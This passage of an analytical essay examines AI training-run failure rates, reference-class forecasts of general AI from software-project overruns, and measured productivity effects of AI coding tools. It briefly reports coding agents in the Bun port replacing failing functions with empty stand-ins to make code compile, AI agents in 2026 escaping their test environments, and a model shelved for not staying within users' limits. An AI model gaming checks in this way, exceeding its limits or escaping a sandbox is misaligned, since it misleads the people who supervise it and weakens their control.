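| OPT-175B | 992 | 105 or more in two months, hardware only | Not reported |
| MegaScale | Over 10,000 | Over 100 in several weeks | Over 90% |
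| Llama 3 | About 16,000 | 466 in 54 days, 47 of them planned | Over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | Not reported | Up to 97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | About 9 a day | 95% to 97% |

### Beyond 100,000 chips

Meta's engineers found that the usual training method breaks down at about 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, and restarting takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. That figure seems optimistic because it doesn't count the work lost since the last checkpoint. Restarts also get slower with scale. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

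The 18-minute figure is shorter than the 32,000-chip job suggests. With eight chips to a server, that job's failure rate implies an interruption about every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips. Either larger clusters fail more often per chip, or the 18-minute estimate is pessimistic.

Meta's solution was to divide the chips into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the network. When a chip fails, its group stops for repair and the other 11 continue after a short stall. The repaired group copies the current weights from a healthy one and rejoins. If the stalls total 3 minutes and the group is away for another 7, the useful share of each 18-minute cycle is

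(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The 3 minutes is partly a projection. Salpekar and colleagues ran one short test on 98,000 chips, in which they disabled one group, and the stalls came to nearly 5 minutes. About 45 seconds came from a bug, and another 45 from software that smooths the data centre's power use when all the chips stop at once. The engineers had remedies for both but had not repeated the test. The measured stalls imply about 72% useful time. They checked that losing a group does not harm the finished network, but only with small models on 256 chips.

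Lanier's "breaks before it bends" fairly describes a run in which one failed chip stops 100,000. With 12 groups, a failure stalls the run briefly and then slows it by a twelfth until the repair is complete, so the run mostly bends. Meta's engineers achieved this with ordinary hand-written software, so such software does not have to be brittle.

### Hardware faults and software faults

Hardware causes most interruptions in Meta's training runs. In the Llama 3 run, hardware caused about 78% of unexpected interruptions and software bugs caused 13%. In the newer 32,000-chip job, hardware again caused 78%, while software bugs fell to 7% and faults in the operating system's core caused another 6%. The most common single cause in that job was the memory attached to the chips.

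Software plays a larger part in ByteDance's records. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of 92 incidents in a month of jobs on more than 2,000 chips. Errors in the code or settings of users training the models caused 47, and the infrastructure, which includes software, caused 45. The study covered only three symptoms, such as a job that hangs, so the even split may not hold for failures in general. Still, *L4* (2025), a study of training failures in jobs that averaged 941 chips, also identifies hardware and users' errors as the main causes.

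Faulty hardware and faulty software can produce the same symptom. For example, an illegal memory access may come from a broken memory chip or from code that mishandles texts of different lengths. This is a bigger problem in long runs because engineers keep changing the code. They do this because methods that worked in small tests are often slow at full scale, and later stages of training need different data and settings. Across 778,135 ByteDance jobs of all sizes, 17% of incidents were engineers stopping a job on purpose to change its code or data. If a run fails just after an update, ByteDance's system can restore the old code to check whether the update caused the failure. It also holds some updates until the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway.

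Correctly diagnosing a failure matters because a faulty machine that stays in the run will interrupt it again. NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, reports in *Nemotron-H* (2025) that identifying and excluding the right component made the time between failures 3.3 times longer. Predicting failures is harder. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 751 measurements from a 504-chip cluster before ten chip failures and found no single measurement that consistently gave warning.

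### Errors that raise no alarm

Chips sometimes produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions it caused in the Llama 3 run and Google's estimate that it occurs every week or two during Gemini training. One wrong result can spread to every chip because the chips combine their results at each step. To test how much harm a single chip can do, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected faults while training small models and found that some of the faults seriously corrupted the training.

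These faults are rare but slow to find. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Meta now looks for bad servers by running the same training job on each one, with all randomness removed, and comparing the results. At ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of such faults.

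Small errors are harder to detect in a network because it tolerates them. If a payroll program adds wrongly, someone soon complains, but a network that receives a slightly wrong update may keep improving.

Software can also fail silently. While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI ran into a bug in the summation function of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* reports that the bug appeared rarely but persisted throughout the run. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* adds that it produced wrong results without warning and took a lot of work to isolate. Both are second-hand summaries of a discussion OpenAI published. Such a rare error looks much like a fault in a few chips, which may partly explain why it took so long to find.

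Scaling up also meant rebuilding older software. A page of notes called *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4. The rebuilding seems to have helped, since Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI could now retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's service

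Ordinary software can also make a finished network's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the poor answers its Claude models gave some users in August and early September 2025 to bugs in the software that runs the models.

The first bug, on 5 August, sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one request misdirected.

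On 25 August engineers introduced a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into program code.

The third bug was in a fast approximate routine that finds the most likely candidates when a model picks its next word. In December 2024 engineers found that the most likely word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But for months the workaround had also been hiding the third bug, which sometimes made the routine return completely wrong results. Whether this happened depended on details such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on.

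Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different machines. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, as users' complaints mounted. It fixed the routing bug on the last affected platform on 18 September, six weeks after the bug began.

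### How much time the failures cost

Published training runs on up to about 32,000 chips lost between 3% and 10% of their time to failures and restarts. Companies reported these figures about their own systems, and they are more likely to write about runs that went well. The figures also exclude cancelled projects and deliberate pauses. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after agents got out of their test environments.

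Slow code can waste more computing power than failures do, and useful time does not measure that waste. Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance trained the same model on 12,288 chips with two programs. The chips reached 55% of their theoretical speed with ByteDance's own software and 41% with a standard open-source program. That is a gain of about a third, whereas raising useful time from 90% to 97% gains 8%. They also found that one run got slower week by week because of irregular clean-up of unused memory and a few other pieces of code.

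Engineering has kept pace with scale up to about 32,000 chips, since the share of time spent on useful work has held steady or risen while the number of chips tripled. It is not yet clear that this holds at 100,000 chips, where the only evidence is one short test.

Failures would only slightly delay the progress that a hardware-driven forecast predicts. If the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months, losing 10% of it to failures delays progress by about a month. The delay is about three months if 72% of training time is useful, and about seven months if 44% is.

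## Failure rates of large software projects as a base rate for general AI

A training run can be interrupted hundreds of times and still finish nearly on time, but large software projects have a much worse reputation. If most of them run late or fail, a critic can argue that a program with general intelligence, which would be more ambitious than any of them, probably will too. This argument treats past software projects as a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate for a new one.

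### How reference-class forecasting works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team in Israel that was writing a new school curriculum. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up, and that the others had all taken between seven and ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, uses this story to introduce reference-class forecasting, which the British government had adopted for large transport projects in 2004. The method works as follows:

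1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project.
2. Find out how those projects turned out, and how often each outcome occurred.
3. Place the new project within that distribution.
4. Move the planners' own estimate towards the class average, and widen its range to match the spread of the class.

A simple formula for the last step is

class average + *r* × (planners' estimate − class average)

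where *r* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well such estimates have predicted outcomes in the past. Suppose *r* is 0.2. Kahneman's team guessed about two years, and the comparable teams that finished took about 8.5 years on average, so the adjusted estimate is 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years. The 40% chance of never finishing applies as well.

The result depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and Flyvbjerg concedes that this choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. General AI is an extreme example of such a technology.

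### The CHAOS figures and their critics

The most quoted statistics on software failure come from the Standish Group, a consultancy. Its 1994 CHAOS report classified 16% of projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as failed, and put the average cost overrun at 189%.

Jørgensen and Moløkken found in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that Standish's publications described its 189% cost figure inconsistently. Some called it the overrun, and others the total cost as a share of the estimate, which would make the overrun 89%. One description included cancelled projects without explaining how an unfinished project could have a final cost. Standish had also asked executives to share "failure stories", which is a poor way to find typical projects. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it had chosen its sample, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving its business away.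 Three surveys they reviewed, from 1984 to 1992, had found average overruns of 33% or 34%.

Standish's later overrun figures also fell too fast to be believable, from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998. According to InfoQ, the 1996 survey showed the share of failed projects rising to 40% while overruns fell, and Standish withheld the results while looking for an explanation.

*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects and found that the results did not reflect reality at all. One problem is that the definitions judge a project against its own estimate. A company that doubles every estimate and nearly always comes in under budget looks far more successful than one that estimates honestly and slightly overruns its budget on half its projects, though the first company's programmers may be no better.

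In every study of overruns, including the careful ones, the overruns reflect how optimistic the planners were as well as how hard the work was. They are still relevant to AI timelines, because a forecast date can also be too optimistic.

### What a long tail does to an average

Better data show that most software projects come in close to budget and a minority go far over. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) studied 1,471 large projects, 92% of them from public agencies. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. That sixth alone would have added 33 points to the overall average, so the other projects must have averaged about 8% under budget.

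Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, extended the work to 4,677 projects with known overruns. The median project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, while the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. Only 495 projects, or 11%, cost more than twice their estimate. (The paper's figure of 26.5% is a share of the 1,870 projects that overran, as the researchers explained in an *Author's clarification* (2023).)

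Those 495 projects approximately follow a power law. The share of them that exceeds *x* times the estimate is

(*x*/2)^(−1.3)

so about 12% of them cost more than ten times the estimate. On this formula their average cost is 2 × 1.3/0.3, or 8.7 times the estimate. If the other 89% of projects came in on budget on average, the overall average is

0.106 × 8.7 + 0.894 × 1.0 = 1.8

which matches the measured figure. One project in nine therefore accounts for half of the average.

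The tail is even fatter among the worst cases. Over part of the range, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a power law so flat that it has no finite average. The average of a sample does not converge as the sample grows, because a bigger sample is likely to include an overrun large enough to raise it again. The largest overrun in their data was 280-fold, on a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. In dollars, a single project that cost $8.7 billion accounts for about $2.3 million of the $14.7 million average.

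Moving an estimate towards the class average makes little sense if the average is unstable. A forecaster can still give the typical outcome and the chance of a disaster separately. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the disasters come from dependencies between components. In their simulation of a system with 300 components, a problem in one spread to every component that relied on it, and the total costs followed a similar power law. They assumed that each overrun passed on in full, so the simulation shows only that dependencies could produce the pattern.

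Their data also leave out cancelled projects, which probably went worse than the ones that finished.

### Size and cancellation

Capers Jones has published the best-known figures on project cancellation. His *Conflict and Litigation Between Software Clients and Developers* (2000) reprints them from a 1995 book.

| Size in function points | Early or on time | Late | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
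| 100 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 18% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 24% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 21% | 65% |

Jones compares software consultants to physicians because clients mostly call them in when something is wrong. His sample may therefore overrepresent failing projects. In *Software PM and PM software* he writes that "over 20 percent" of systems with 10,000 function points or more fail or are cancelled, which is less than half the rate in his table. His failure rates are unreliable, though it is plausible that the risk rises with size.

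Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in overruns between small, medium and large projects, which seems to contradict Jones. But both could be right if companies tend to cancel troubled large projects and finish troubled small ones at several times the budget.

According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, the American retailer Kmart began a $1.4 billion modernisation of its computer systems in 2000. By 2001 it had realised that the new system was so heavily customised that maintaining it would cost too much. It then launched a $600 million project to update its supply-chain software. That project failed in 2002, and the two failures contributed to Kmart's bankruptcy that year, though the company was already losing ground to its competitors.

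### Kurzweil's ten years under two reference classes

Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence to arrive in 2029, ten years after the hardware. A base-rate forecast for those ten years depends heavily on the choice of reference class.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) found that public-sector software projects typically took 24% longer than planned. An overrun of that size would stretch a ten-year forecast to a little over 12 years and move the date to about 2031. Schedules slipped by almost 70% for the worst sixth of projects in the 2011 study, which would give 2036. But the curriculum teams took 3.5 to 5 times as long as Kahneman's team had expected to need, which would put the date between 2054 and 2069, with a 40% chance that general AI never arrives.

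The software figures come from projects that lasted about three years on average and used known methods. The curriculum teams were doing something new, as AI researchers are, but their figures are one expert's recollection and have nothing to do with software. Neither reference class is good enough to predict when general AI will arrive.

### How general AI differs from a software project

Ordinary software rarely has a fixed specification, so the lack of one does little to set general AI apart. Jones reports in *Preventing Software Failure* that requirements change by about 1% a month, and that one three-year project delivered 289% more functions than its first specification listed.

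A more important difference is that a language model that falls short of its developer's target can still be worth selling, whereas a payroll system that gets a fifth of the payslips wrong is useless. Building a tenth of a payroll system also doesn't show whether the rest will work, but AI developers train small networks first and use the results to predict how a large one will perform, so they can discover many failures without paying to train the large one.

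The number of attempts also matters, because a forecast of when general AI will first exist depends only on the first success, and several companies are trying at once. Kmart, by contrast, needed its own system, so a competitor's success didn't help it.

Suppose each attempt has a 65% chance of failing, the rate Jones gives for the largest projects. If the attempts are independent, the chance that five of them all fail is 0.65^5, or about 12%.

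Attempts are unlikely to be independent, however. Developers use similar networks, much of the same public text and chips mostly from one supplier. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the method they share cannot produce general AI, in which case every attempt fails. For a single attempt to still have a 65% chance of failure overall, it must fail about 42% of the time when the method can work.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, independent | Chance of at least one success, shared method |
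|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 73% | 56% |
| 5 | 88% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% |

If all the companies share a method, the chance that at least one succeeds cannot exceed 60%, however many try. Adding one team with an unrelated method and the same 35% chance would raise that limit to 74%, a larger gain than expanding from three teams to ten.

The history of AI suggests a risk that many projects will fail for the same reason. In the 1980s many groups built expert systems, but they all relied on people to write the rules, so more groups would hardly have helped to produce common sense. Such failures need not be permanent, since researchers eventually changed methods, but the change took decades.

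### AI models that companies delayed or dropped

Companies have also dropped large AI models. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 as the largest of its Llama 4 models, postponed it, and a year later introduced a new line, Muse Spark. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to an October 2026 article in United Daily News, and announced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it did not reliably stay within users' limits.

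These cases would count as delays or cancellations in Jones's table, but they did little to slow the field. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising. Each company also had other models to sell and, unlike Kmart, could try again.

Three cases do not give a failure rate, because companies do not publish how many large models they start. The true number of failures is probably higher, since a model that a company drops before announcing it may leave no public record. The cases are also poor evidence on whether failures are independent. The 2026 training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that shared causes may be becoming more important.

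### Davidson's reference classes

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, avoided the problem of counting separate projects by asking how often whole fields succeed. He defined general AI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human.

His model treats each calendar year as one trial that may or may not produce general AI, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. A forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first year, the year when serious work began, what counts as a trial, and how quickly repeated failure should lower the chance. In the simplest version, if the first year's chance is *p* and *n* years have failed, the chance for the next year is

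1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

If *p*, the chance of achieving general AI in the first year, is 1/300 and the count starts in 1956, then 64 years had passed without success by 2020, and the chance for the next year was 1 in 364. The total chance from then to 2036 is about 4%.

The result depends mostly on *p*, which Davidson chose using reference classes. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build and that many experts think feasible. Open Philanthropy's summary gives such a technology at least a 5% chance of arriving within the first 50 years of effort, which implies at least a 1% chance of general AI by 2036 and 7% by 2100. He also considered technologies that transform work and society. Davidson favoured values of *p* between 1/1,000 and 1/100. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%.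 The central estimate is higher than the 4% in the simple example partly because he also considered counting trials by research effort and computing power, both of which have grown quickly.

Davidson's class is better suited to the question than Jones's or Flyvbjerg's, because a whole field already includes its cancelled projects, its rival teams and any failures they share. The forecaster therefore does not have to guess how strongly the attempts are linked. But Davidson skipped the second step of the method, which is to collect data on how often ambitious fields succeed, and argued from examples that they often do. Relying on examples probably makes the class look too successful, because successful technologies are much easier to remember than abandoned ones.

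One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* also questioned whether the idea of a trial applies to general AI, calling the model "useless" because general AI has no clear-cut first attempt. Another replied that the assumption makes little difference to the result, which depends mostly on the first-year chance and the reference classes used to estimate it.

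A more serious limitation for a forecaster in 2026 is that the model counts each year only as a success or a failure. Six more years without general AI lower the next year's chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, even though the best AI systems improved enormously during those years.

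## What AI coding tools have done to software productivity

The records of slow growth in programmers' productivity mostly end before AI coding tools existed. In June 2022 the code-hosting site GitHub launched Copilot, the first such tool that large numbers of programmers adopted. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. By 2025 companies were also selling coding agents. Estimates of these tools' effect on programmers range from a 19% slowdown to more than a doubling of output.

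### Trials of code completion

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an early controlled trial of Copilot that asked programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists this trial as one of three randomized trials in which developers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster. Smaller studies of code completion had found modest gains or none, even though participants liked the tools.

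Writing a web server from scratch suits an AI coding tool well because everyone agrees what the server should do and there is no existing code for it to fit into. Most professional programming means changing a large program that other people wrote, and trials of isolated tasks provide little evidence about how the tools affect that work.

### Experienced developers who were slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI on real work of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their mature open-source projects for an average of five years, and collected 246 tasks. They randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI,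 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI.

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and developers who know their code this well have the least to gain from help. Their misjudgment matters more than the slowdown, because many later claims about AI's benefits rely on developers' own estimates.

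METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

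METR doubts its own figures. Developers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they expected AI to speed up those tasks, so the sample underrepresents the work where AI helps most. According to METR's progress report of the same month, many developers were also running agents on several tasks at once, which makes time per task an unreliable measure. For example, a developer who could do three jobs by hand in an hour each might instead give them all to agents that finish together after two hours. Each job would appear to take twice as long with AI, although the developer would finish all three an hour sooner. METR concludes that AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, but that the experiment cannot show by how much.

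### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. He et al. obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

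Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. attribute only part of that increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to control for trends that affected everybody. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up over months of use.

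The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of the tools.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, which a public target tempts them to do. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

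The company was a favourable place to test AI because it set no limit on spending. By April 2026 the average developer was using $856 of Claude Code each month, or about $19 per pull request. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Even so, a 1.46-fold gain in little more than a year is far faster than anything in the older project records, where output took at least 25 years to double.

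The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This partly reconciles the studies, because METR's developers worked on mature projects while the early trials used new, self-contained tasks. Short trials also miss any effects that build up over months of practice.

### From lines of code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub across three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because current developers who seem not to use AI may be using it undetected. The table shows output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of what it would otherwise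 have been.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

These multiples average the percentage gains of individuals, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. The total gain could be much smaller than the average, since agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active.

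Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or users take time to discover them, and the data are consistent with both. The data also exclude the software that companies write for themselves, which is most of what the older productivity records covered.

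### Why delivery lags behind code

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. Each stage of production combines what the previous stage supplied with human effort, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. If neither can easily replace the other, more code produces little extra software. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one replaces the other, at 0.25. Suppose code and human effort count equally, and both start at 1. One stage's output is then

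(½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Several such stages in a row can shrink a 17-fold gain in lines to a 1.3-fold gain in releases. The mechanism is the one behind Brooks's limit, with the human stages as the work that the tool leaves alone.

Code review is the stage with the best data. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests increased 3.1-fold but reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

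| Share of pull requests | Before the AI drive | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up by using software to check code and by having people approve more changes without comment. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests that month.

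Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though maintainers may read changes without leaving a record. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment.

AI developers are also cutting back on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, and finds that human review falls as signs of automation increase. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests it depends more on who submits the code than on the code itself.

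Nobody has measured how much effort goes into deciding what to build, which Brooks considered the hard part. The unused apps are indirect evidence for his view, as is the finding by He and colleagues that managers gained most from AI, about 86%. Managers already spend much of their time deciding what their teams should build, and the tools may have made up for their lack of time to code. The sample included only 42 managers, so this finding is only suggestive.

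### Quality and the cost of maintenance

Faster coding would help little if programmers had to use the time they saved on repairs. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. Soon after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about slow decay, because reversals within weeks reveal obvious mistakes but not code that works and is hard to change.

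The longer-term studies that He and colleagues review have conflicting results. In earlier work on Cursor in open-source projects, He and a partly different team found a short-lived gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity. Other researchers found that programmers rewrite agent-written code more often, that AI-generated code adds technical debt, and that a shrinking group of experienced reviewers does the extra maintenance. By contrast, a controlled experiment found no penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI.

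I give more weight to the observational studies on this point because the problems they describe build up over a long time and across many people's changes, and short experiments are poorly suited to detecting them. But XCON took eight years to become hard to change, and most agent-written code is less than two years old.

### Bun's move to a new language in 11 days

If checking is the bottleneck, AI should help most where checking is already automatic. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and bundles related tools. He wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. The Rust language rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026.

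He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had it write the decisions down as a guide. About 64 copies of an unreleased model, Claude Fable 5, then worked in parallel. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the Rust code, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The first full compile produced about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed.

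Sumner supervised the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. Early on, agents working in the same folder undid one another's changes. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, they replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins. He stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The final check was Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million assertions. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it worked unchanged on the Rust version. Without it, somebody would have had to read over a million new lines of code, which would take 2,000 hours at 500 lines an hour.

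Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code updated a file list inside an assertion, a line that checks that something is true. Zig runs the contents of an assertion in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent looked almost identical, but its contents are left out of the version that users receive, so the list stopped updating. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

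At list prices the model's work cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. That is roughly 700 working days against 11, a gain of about 60-fold. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model, and his estimate leaves out the clean-up after merging. Anthropic did begin shipping the translation inside Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) found traces of it in his own copy.

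A port is an extreme case, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. By Brooks's formula, a 60-fold gain is possible only if more than 98% of the labour was accidental. That is believable for a translation, but not for the first version of Bun, when Sumner was still deciding what to make.

### Brooks's three measures

Brooks's decade without a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity ended in 1996. If a new decade started with Copilot in 2022, it will end in 2032.

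Productivity is the closest to passing Brooks's tenfold mark. Lines of code have already risen more than tenfold, but they are the measure that distorted the older records. Releases have risen by 30%, and estimates for pull requests range from 1.1 to 2.5 times. A tenfold gain in delivered software by 2032 would require review, testing and design to speed up about as much as coding has. AI has passed Brooks's mark in a single project, Bun, where tests already defined success.

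There is no sign of a tenfold gain in reliability. The flat rate of reversed changes suggests that AI-written code is about as dependable as the code it replaced. AI may raise reliability indirectly by making it practical to move old programs into safer languages. Before Bun was ported to Rust, it leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time it packaged a project. After packaging a project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609. Rust's automatic memory clean-up accounts for much of the difference, but Sumner says his team would never have done the translation by hand.

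The evidence suggests that AI coding tools make software more complex. Complexity rose in the projects that adopted Cursor, and Bun grew from about 535,000 lines to about 780,000, though the two counts may treat comments differently. Brooks thought complexity was an essential part of a program, and tools that make code easier to produce give programmers less reason to limit complexity.

### AI-written code at Anthropic

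The companies that build AI are also among its heaviest users. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. These figures imply that people were writing up to 1.6 times as much code as in 2024, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how much labour the company saved.

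Anthropic's staff also estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The developers METR studied misjudged a much smaller effect, and Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR's survey of technical workers produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. These figures can all be true if code is a small part of what limits research and the rest is choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results.

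Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, goes further. He argues that if the extra code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. It is doubtful that the extra code is that good and concise, since the GitHub developers' lines of code rose 17-fold while their releases rose 1.3-fold. Anthropic's engineers may use agents better than the average GitHub user, but nobody outside the company can check this.

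### Whether the gains feed back into AI progress

If AI tools speed up AI research, each generation of models could help build the next one faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even without additional researchers or chips.

Their calculation follows one turn of the loop. If better algorithms make training ten times more efficient, a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points on past trends. The easiest improvements are then gone, so they estimate that keeping up the same rate of progress takes about ten times as much research effort. The loop sustains itself if a model that is 15 points better supplies that tenfold increase, or about 15% more effort for each index point.

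For the current figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI had roughly no benefit in early 2025 and accepted the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported later. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure is about 4% per point.

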